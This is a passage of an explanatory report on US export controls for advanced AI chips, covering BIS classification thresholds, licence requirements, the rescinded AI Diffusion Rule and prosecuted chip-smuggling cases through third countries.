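# Export controls on advanced AI chips: preventing diversion and what the rules mean for firms and their deals

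## What the chip controls are for and how they are built

Export controls on advanced AI chips are US restrictions on the sale of the processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. They began in October 2022 with sales to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, has widened them several times since. They now cover chips that foreign factories make and foreign dealers sell, and since November 2026 they also limit who may rent large amounts of computing power from data centers abroad. Companies do much of the daily work. A chip maker, server builder or cloud provider must identify its customers, apply for any licence it needs, and watch for diversion, the movement of a chip to a user, place or use that BIS has not authorised, often through a third country.

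### Why computing power, and why chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its fullest account of the reasoning behind the chip controls in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2022 controls rested on a finding that certain foreign militaries and intelligence services would use AI to plan faster, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and track citizens on a large scale. By 2025 BIS was also concerned that capable models would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's remote-access rule, lists much the same risks, but following Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where older documents have "AI". These are official forecasts of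 what models will make possible, and BIS cites government threat assessments for them without setting out the underlying evidence.

Export controls target chips because they are easier to control than the designs and trained models behind AI. Developers publish many model designs, and competitors can often reconstruct the rest. Training turns a design into a useful model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and BIS points out that a thief who copies a file of weights can send it anywhere in an instant. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed in a building with a power supply, and training a leading model takes a great many in one cluster. Officials can therefore require permission for each sale. BIS also relied on the growth in computing power, which leading developers had raised by many orders of magnitude for their largest models in a decade, with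 far larger clusters planned by 2030. If a frontier model came to need far fewer chips, a limit on quantity would be less effective.

### The parts of the system

The legal authority for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the President regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Commerce uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The United States claims jurisdiction over any item "subject to the EAR", but selling such an item does not necessarily require a licence. The items most likely to need one appear on the Commerce Control List, each under a classification number. Chips above set thresholds of computing power are classified as 3A090, and computers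 containing them as 4A090. Both numbers have a stronger tier, marked ".a", and a weaker one, marked ".b", a distinction that later caused considerable trouble.

The controls cover three kinds of movement. Sending a server from Texas to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to Indonesia, that is a reexport, and if the buyer hands it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Remote use of chips was long outside the controls. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The remote-access rule narrows that position by controlling the chips that go into the data center.

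Whether a movement needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain other countries of concern. Controls on users include the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses, and a headquarters test, which depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its head office. Controls on use cover, for example, items intended for certain supercomputers.

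The type of control also affects whether a seller can break the rule unknowingly. The headquarters test began as a control on users, so it applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of who the buyer was, which under the EAR includes being aware that a fact is highly probable. Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* that a control tied to the item and its destination imposes strict liability, so an honest mistake is still a violation.

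A seller that needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that a seller may use without applying if it meets the conditions.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips are made in Asia and may never enter the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Advanced chip production depends heavily on American design software and tools, so the rule covers a wide range of chips. The version for advanced computing also has a destination condition, which used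 to depend largely on country groups. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced those groups with "worldwide".

Suppose a Taiwanese foundry makes an advanced chip and a distributor sells it to a company in Singapore. The chip is subject to the EAR because US tools helped to make it and the rule applies worldwide, even though no American took part in the sale. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that the sale needs a licence. Since 19 November 2026, sales to Singapore have generally needed one, because BIS then added Singapore and four other countries to the destinations for which advanced chips require a licence. The change excludes companies that have a US headquarters or parent. Before that date, the need for a licence depended mainly on who the buyer and its parent were.

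BIS can also apply a version of the rule to named companies. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List and marked them so that foreign foundries would need a licence to send them the chips they had ordered (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In December 2024 it created further versions aimed at the equipment for making advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

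The de minimis rule, by contrast, normally leaves a foreign-made product outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up only a small part of its value, usually no more than 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. A manufacturer could use this exemption to get around a chip control by building the chip into a larger foreign machine. BIS has blocked this workaround for the remote-access control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "see-through" provision, under which a covered US-origin item stays covered after it is built into a foreign product, however small its share of the value.

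### The main steps

The table is based on rules that include BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips and certain chipmaking equipment going to China. |
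| October 2023 | BIS revises the chip thresholds, adds more countries and introduces the headquarters test. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and a rule on the checks that foundries must make. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves review of certain chips for China from presumed denial to case by case. |
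| May 2026 | GAO finds the AI Diffusion Rule still in effect; BIS confirms the headquarters test. |
| November 2026 | BIS issues the remote-access rule and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave firms until 15 May to comply. Citing press reports, BIS wrote that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the earlier controls did not cover. To close this gap, the rule required a licence to send the stronger tier of chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for places that BIS trusted.

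Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the result as three tiers of countries. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. A company whose headquarters and ultimate parent were both in that tier could receive chips there without a licence once it had signed a certification that it would not pass the chips to barred users, move them to companies outside the tier, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The bottom tier consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau, where the existing restrictions did not change.

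All other countries were in a middle tier. Buyers there could get small quantities after the exporter notified BIS. Larger orders counted against a countrywide allocation that BIS set for 2025 to 2027. A data center operator that accepted strict security measures could become a "validated end user" and buy much more. The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, which covered only the most advanced closed models. It added no restrictions on open-weight models or on using a model over the internet.

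The Trump administration disliked nearly all of this. In its press release of 13 May 2025, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, BIS objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Commerce also called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. According to Steptoe, several prominent technology firms attacked the rule in public, while other AI companies supported it.

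Two of the objections have merit. The top tier left out Poland, Portugal and Austria, all members of the European Union. An exporter to the middle tier would have had to know the chip's classification, the buyer's parent company and validation status, and how much of the country's allocation was left. But dropping the rule did not address subsidiaries buying chips in third countries, and that problem returned within a year.

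### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

In the press release, issued two days before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, and its head, Under Secretary Kessler, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release does not amend a regulation. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted that nobody could yet tell what a replacement would require or when it would come. Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) that BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March.

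On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected this because the order covered every regulated party and was not a provisional step in any process.

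Law firms gave different advice about the decision. Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought it changed nothing for companies working under the older rules. Pillsbury told exporters to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule because the government has five years to bring a case. Pillsbury's advice was more cautious, but following it would have meant screening sales against a rule that the responsible agency had disowned.

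The confusion did the most damage to the headquarters test, which since November 2023 had required sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. For the stronger tier of chips only, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from the user controls into its new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then stopped enforcing the rule, so on a literal reading, a server builder selling to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones.

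An anonymous memo making this argument circulated in the government at the end of May 2026. BIS replied on 31 May with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force for the stronger chips. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the policy of non-enforcement had never covered it.

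*Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report by Hawkins, found that at least some in the administration believed such sales had been legal until that Sunday, while a BIS official insisted that the loophole had never existed. Some firms had kept applying for licences, for instance to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia and its rival AMD were under separate restrictions, so whether the sales were legal mattered mainly for the companies that build their chips into servers. The number of chips sold this way is unknown. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by Freifeld and Potkin in Reuters, thought that Chinese companies had been buying them "very likely at scale", but Hawkins could not establish that any such sale took place.

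Two law firms read the guidance differently. Baker McKenzie saw it as a return to the 2023 control on users, which a seller breaks only if it has knowledge. Hogan Lovells saw it as imposing strict liability, because BIS had placed the requirement in the section on destinations. The text better supports Hogan Lovells's reading, since BIS cites that section by number. On that reading, a seller breaks the rule even if the customer deceived it about having a Chinese parent.

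The remote-access rule finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The headquarters test also remains. BIS wrote in the announcement that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which is hard to reconcile with guidance, issued less than six months earlier, that applied the headquarters test through a paragraph from that rule. The rescission also leaves the status of earlier sales unsettled. If BIS maintains that the licence requirement never lapsed, a server builder that sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence in the summer of 2025 could face a case until the summer of 2030.

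## Working out whether a chip sale needs a licence

A seller classifies the product, then checks its destination, the buyer's ownership, the lists of restricted parties and the intended use. Any one of these can create a licence requirement, so a seller who finds none at one step must still check the rest. Classification comes first because the special controls on destination and ownership apply only to chips above set performance levels. The Entity List and some of the controls on use also cover ordinary processors and software.

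### Measuring the chip

BIS measures a chip by its computing power and by how densely that power is packed. The measure of power is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in its February 2025 text of entry 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists mostly of these operations. Datasheets conventionally count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A seller can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion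 operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means dies made with more advanced processes. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their TPP before dividing.

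| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These are the February 2025 figures, and BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to them. The density test makes it harder to avoid the control by selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one, but a chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both tiers at any density.

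Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used to train large models, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold for the stronger tier. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the rate for dense ones.

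The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, uses a cut-down version of the same die. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. It falls well short of the stronger tier. The first route into the weaker tier, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400, which the H20 misses by 32 points, or about four trillion operations per second. The second route requires a TPP of at least 1,600, which the H20 easily exceeds, and a density of at least 3.2, which it doesn't reach because its die is so large. At the same speed, a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have put the H20 in 3A090.b. A chip outside these general thresholds can still need a licence, as the H20 has since April 2025, when the US government wrote to Nvidia directly to impose the requirement.

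Classification also depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. If it did neither, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both tiers, which excludes most gaming hardware. A chip at 4,800 or above is in the stronger tier, 3A090.a, whatever its market. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,285, is an example. Under the February 2025 text, sellers of non-data-center chips in this tier can consider a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which is not open to data center chips in the same tier.

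A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It applies to memory sold separately and requires a licence only for Macau and the D:5 countries. Memory that the maker has packaged with a processor does not need its own classification if processing is the main function of the finished chip.

### Servers and other products

Few buyers order bare chips. Entry 4A090 covers whole computers as well as electronic assemblies and components, and a server with H100 chips falls under 4A090.a.

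The thresholds apply to each chip, not to the server as a whole. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than a single H100, but a server containing them is not in 4A090 because no chip inside it crosses a threshold. A server with one H100 is in 4A090, despite its lower TPP. A buyer can therefore assemble substantial computing power from products below the thresholds, although a separate control on supercomputers may then apply.

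A server may also belong under an older entry for some other feature, most often encryption. To keep the chip control in force for such items, the Bureau of Industry and Security added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries in October 2023, replacing a loose reference to any other listed item that met the chip parameters. A server otherwise classified as an encryption product under 5A002 now goes into 5A002.z if it contains a controlled chip. The exact paragraph depends on the chip's tier, so an H100 server can be in 5A002.z.1.a and one with a weaker controlled chip in 5A002.z.1.b. In June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of the section with the main chip licence requirements, included long lists of these paragraphs, together with related software and technology.

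BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese-owned buyers mostly discussed ".a" items, which left some doubt about whether it covered the .z entries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, confirmed that the guidance also covers 4A090.a servers and .z products containing .a chips. The encryption in a server therefore does not exempt its sale from the headquarters test.

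### Where the chip goes

Once the chip is classified, the seller looks up the country of delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for advanced computing items going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS had extended the controls to D:1 and D:4 in October 2023, which brought in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others. The 2023 controls excluded countries in these groups that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, which are groups of US partners.

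Since 19 November 2026, the list of destinations has also included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose them because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. As BIS describes it, the requirement has no minimum quantity, so a single server can need a licence. A seller whose goods were already on the way may be able to use a 30-day savings clause, which Morrison Foerster describes as conditional.

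The exclusion for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the exporter, or whoever makes the reexport or transfer, reports to BIS. Morrison Foerster reads it as requiring the ultimate consignee or the end user to be such a company. On that reading, buying from an American dealer does not help a Thai customer, because the customer is still the one who receives and uses the chips.

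Under the headquarters test alone, a seller in Singapore had to rule out a Chinese parent, which can be difficult when the owner wants to stay hidden. With this exclusion, the seller now needs a licence unless it can show that the customer is American. This is simpler to apply and harder to evade with a shell company, but it also covers firms with no link to China. A Japanese or German cloud provider building in Malaysia needs a licence for the same servers that an American competitor can import without one.

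An American company owned by a Chinese parent appears to satisfy the exclusion, which accepts either a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, but it would still fail the separate headquarters test. The rule's treatment of weaker chips is less clear than short descriptions of it suggest. BIS places the five-country requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which before the amendment covered only the stronger tier. The weaker tier had its own paragraph and a narrower set of countries. Morrison Foerster, however, describes the new requirement as applying to advanced computing items in general. A seller of 3A090.b chips to Thailand should check the amended paragraph before relying on the old division between tiers.

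### Who owns the buyer

The headquarters test applies to chips going anywhere outside the United States, and it covers any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* adds that the seller must check the end user as well as its immediate customer. The test therefore still applies when a locally owned distributor is buying for a Chinese company's subsidiary.

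In 2023 the test covered, among other cases, a Chinese cloud provider operating in a country that could otherwise receive chips freely. The original version of the test, which depends on the seller's knowledge, applied to both tiers of chips. After the AI Diffusion Rule, it applied only to the weaker tier. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 left the stronger tier under section 742.6.

If Hogan Lovells is right that liability is strict, this split had the odd result that a seller deceived about the buyer's parent would break the rule by supplying an H100, but perhaps not by supplying a weaker chip. The November 2026 rule does not clearly restore the knowledge condition for the stronger tier. In the background to that rule, BIS describes the headquarters test as a plain licence requirement, but says the new control on data centers applies when there is "knowledge" of the use. Background text is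 weak evidence about liability, but a seller has little to gain by assuming the more lenient standard.

The test sets no ownership percentage, so a 20 percent stake does not by itself make a Chinese investor the ultimate parent. A company can fail the test even if it is incorporated in Singapore. The test is hard to apply to companies that have moved their management out of China and to joint ventures with no single controlling owner. BIS expects chip exporters to investigate whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control the buyer.

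The May 2026 guidance created an immediate problem for data centers that had already received chips without the necessary licence. General Prohibition Ten in the EAR bars using, storing, servicing or otherwise dealing with an item while knowing that its export broke the rules. An operator that realised from the guidance that a past delivery had needed a licence could therefore have broken the law by continuing to use the chips.

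BIS dealt with this by granting relief until further notice. "Bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR need not stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of the chips because of the guidance. The relief does not mention new deliveries, and it does not excuse the seller that made the original one. BIS also pointed readers to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which firms use to report their own violations. Greenberg Traurig took this as a possible sign of closer enforcement and suggested that firms review their past sales.

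BIS did not define "bona fide operator". In a Japanese-language client alert, Baker McKenzie (2026) said the term could cover several kinds of business in the data center industry. The firm advised operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on a new customer, add capacity or change their services. The advice is sensible because the relief protects operators continuing their existing operations, and an operator that expands is doing something new.

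### Listed parties and the Affiliates Rule

The seller also checks every party to the transaction against the government's lists. The Entity List matters most for chips. A separate Military End-User List names foreign companies that BIS associates with military customers. A sale to a listed party can require a licence even if the goods are well below the 3A090 thresholds, so a listed buyer may need a licence for a server with H20s in a country where other customers can buy it without one.

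Historically, a listing did not automatically cover a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. If a listed Chinese firm set up a new subsidiary, BIS had to find it and list it by name. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to close this gap. Under the rule, a foreign company became subject to the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held 50 percent or more of it, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains. The rule also covered owners under certain Treasury sanctions, and it followed the Treasury's longstanding 50 percent rule.

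Ownership could be direct or indirect, and the seller had to add together the stakes of different listed owners. In Cleary Gottlieb's example, a company on the Military End-User List owns 45 percent of a buyer and a company on the Entity List owns 10 percent. Together they own 55 percent, so the rule applies. Under the rule's principle of "most restrictiveness", the buyer takes on the strictest terms that apply to any of these owners, which here are those of the company with 10 percent. If that company were one of the Huawei companies to which BIS applies a special foreign direct product rule, some foreign-made goods otherwise outside US jurisdiction could also need a licence.

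The rule imposed strict liability. It also treated a significant minority stake as a red flag, a warning sign that requires the seller to inquire further. If the seller knew that a listed company owned part of the buyer but could not determine the percentage, it had to resolve the doubt, find a licence exception or apply for a licence.

For advanced chips, the Affiliates Rule overlaps with the headquarters test, which already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries whether or not the parent is on a list. The rule would add most in two situations. The first is a joint venture owned equally by a listed Chinese company and a local partner, because it may be hard to say that either is the ultimate parent. The second is a sale of products below the chip thresholds, because the headquarters test does not apply to them.

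The rule was in effect for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed in exchange to suspend the worldwide export controls on rare earths it had announced in October 2025. The suspension removed all of the rule's changes to the EAR, including the red flag for minority stakes, and BIS arranged for them to return automatically at the end of the period.

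They did not return on schedule, because BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November. The Affiliates Rule is therefore not in force in early December 2026, but BIS has not withdrawn it. The notice doesn't explain why BIS chose two months. On the same day, China announced its own two-month suspension of export controls on 16 American entities and attributed it to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that BIS is again holding the rule back as part of a bargain with China. If so, the rule's return depends more on those talks than on any finding about diversion, and a seller with deliveries due after 10 January has to prepare for the rule either returning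 or staying suspended.

### What the buyer will do with the chips

A sale that needs no licence under the earlier steps can still need one because of how the chips will be used. The EAR restricts supplies for weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and certain supercomputers, and these controls can apply to products outside 3A090.

The November 2026 rule added a much more common commercial use. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 758 H100s at 15,832 each. The control applies in every country and covers later changes of use, so an operator that was not a party to the original sale may need a licence long after delivery.

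### Three sales

A US cloud company orders 2,000 H100s, built into servers, for its data center in Malaysia. The servers fall under 4A090.a or a corresponding .z entry, and Malaysia is one of the five new destinations, so the sale needs a licence by default. Because the buyer is headquartered in the US, the exclusion lets the server builder ship without a licence if it meets the reporting requirements. The server builder must also consider how the chips will be used. The order has a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, so the cloud company could cross the 12 million threshold by renting well under half of the chips to Chinese customers. If the server builder knows of such a plan, it needs a licence despite the exclusion. If the cloud company makes the plan only after delivery, the cloud company or another party making the transfer must obtain the licence.

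The exclusion also would not cover a later sale of the servers by the cloud company to a Malaysian business. That sale would be an in-country transfer to a buyer without a US headquarters, so it would need its own licence. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the American company places its servers in a building owned by a Malaysian firm. Morrison Foerster's phrase "ultimate consignees or end users" suggests that the American company's role as end user may be enough, but the seller should establish which company has each role before relying on the exclusion.

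In the next example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer orders one server with eight H100s. The sale needs a licence both because Singapore is one of the five destinations and because the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The second ground has existed since November 2023, so the order would have needed a licence even before the latest rule. The small quantity makes no difference, because the 12 million threshold concerns remote use only. BIS created an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers, but it did so for the control on data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, and its description does not extend the exemption to buying the chips.

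If the retailer hid its Chinese parent and posed as a Singaporean company, the seller would formerly have seen no reason to apply for a licence. The destination rule now requires an application whether or not the retailer discloses its parent. Neither that rule nor the headquarters test covers an ordinary server with no 3A090 chip, so whether that sale needs a licence may depend on the buyer's list status. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a Chinese parent's Entity List restrictions do not automatically extend to an unlisted subsidiary. If the suspension lapses in January and the parent owns at least half of the subsidiary, the parent's restrictions will apply to a delivery in February, even under a contract signed in December.

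The third buyer is a Thai company with Thai owners, no listed shareholder and a plan to rent computing power to local hospitals and banks. It wants 100 H100s. Before 19 November 2026, the only licence requirement that applied to this sale was the worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. The seller now needs a licence because Thailand is on the list. The buyer's ownership does not remove that requirement, although it may help the application. Delivering the servers to a warehouse in Japan would not remove it either, because sending them on to Thailand would be a reexport, and a seller that knew the plan would still be supplying a Thai buyer.

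## How chips reach barred users through third countries

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence can have someone else buy the chips. The buyer tells the supplier that the chips are for a customer in Florida, Singapore or Malaysia, then sends them on to the company. By 17 November 2026 federal prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Some defendants have pleaded guilty. Others deny the charges or are out of reach of US authorities, and in those cases the details below are allegations.

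### Front companies

A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the seller does not normally need a licence. A smuggler can therefore register an American company, buy controlled chips from an ordinary dealer and break the law only when the chips leave the country.

A chip-smuggling scheme in Tampa, Florida, used a fake real estate office as a front. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December that a local man had admitted federal export violations. Prosecutors, who had charged four people in November 2025, described two shipments that took 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and two more, of H100 and H200 chips, that agents stopped. The group allegedly used Malaysia and Thailand as transit countries. Chinese buyers were still willing to pay a smuggler for the A100, which dates from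 2020 and has a TPP of 4,992, just enough to put it in the stronger tier of controlled chips.

The same method can move far larger amounts. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on three counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He is accused of smuggling servers to China, and there is no verdict yet. Shell companies and false paperwork appear throughout the four federal cases compared in Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026).

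### False end users

Server suppliers often ask who will use the equipment and may require the buyer to promise not to pass it on. A buyer who lies can get the order approved under its own name.

Singapore has prosecuted alleged chip diversion as fraud. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are. On 27 February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation over server transactions with Dell and Supermicro, which prosecutors valued at about $390 million. One man had allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that a Singapore company would be the end user. The other two had allegedly promised in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised user.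 Officials said the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not identify the models.

The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police then tried to find out whether they had gone further. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud over server purchases, which carry up to 20 years in prison. The ministry reported no verdicts. To prove fraud, prosecutors need only show that someone lied when the servers were bought, not that the servers reached China, so a conviction would not show where the servers are now.

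### Relabelled goods

Smugglers also have to get the chips past freight handlers and customs officers. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case that federal prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025, workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. The shipping papers described the contents as generic computer parts.

A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and had received more than $50 million that originated in China. Prosecutors charged two other men, accusing one of obtaining chips through straw purchasers who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. They accused the other of helping to arrange inspections of the relabelled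 goods and to keep the inspectors from mentioning China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also describes relabelling.

### Servers sent on after delivery

A supplier can lose control of servers a week after delivering them to the address on the order. The largest US prosecution so far concerns servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who had managed its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The prosecutors valued the servers at about $2.5 billion. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* that the chips included Nvidia's H200 and the newer B200.

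Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 (*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers and passed them to customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes how the conspirators replaced the missing servers with "dummy" ones to satisfy inspectors. Surveillance footage allegedly shows Ting-Wei Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). An inspector who counted the machines and checked their serial numbers could therefore have found nothing wrong, and switching the servers on would have been a better test.

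Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin in November 2026, but according to Patel, the court postponed it to March 2027 after the defence revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. Chang is still at large. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the men's alleged conduct broke its policies.

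Resale can also happen without a conspiracy of this kind. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such a deal breaks the rules depends on who ends up with the chips and when the deal was made, because resale to a locally owned Thai or Malaysian company has generally needed a licence only since 19 November 2026.

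### Megaspeed: what the two governments have established

A data center operator has an ordinary reason to order thousands of servers, which makes it a good cover for a barred customer. The case that has drawn the most attention is Megaspeed, a Singapore data center operator that was an Nvidia partner. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, was its chief executive and chairperson until 2025.

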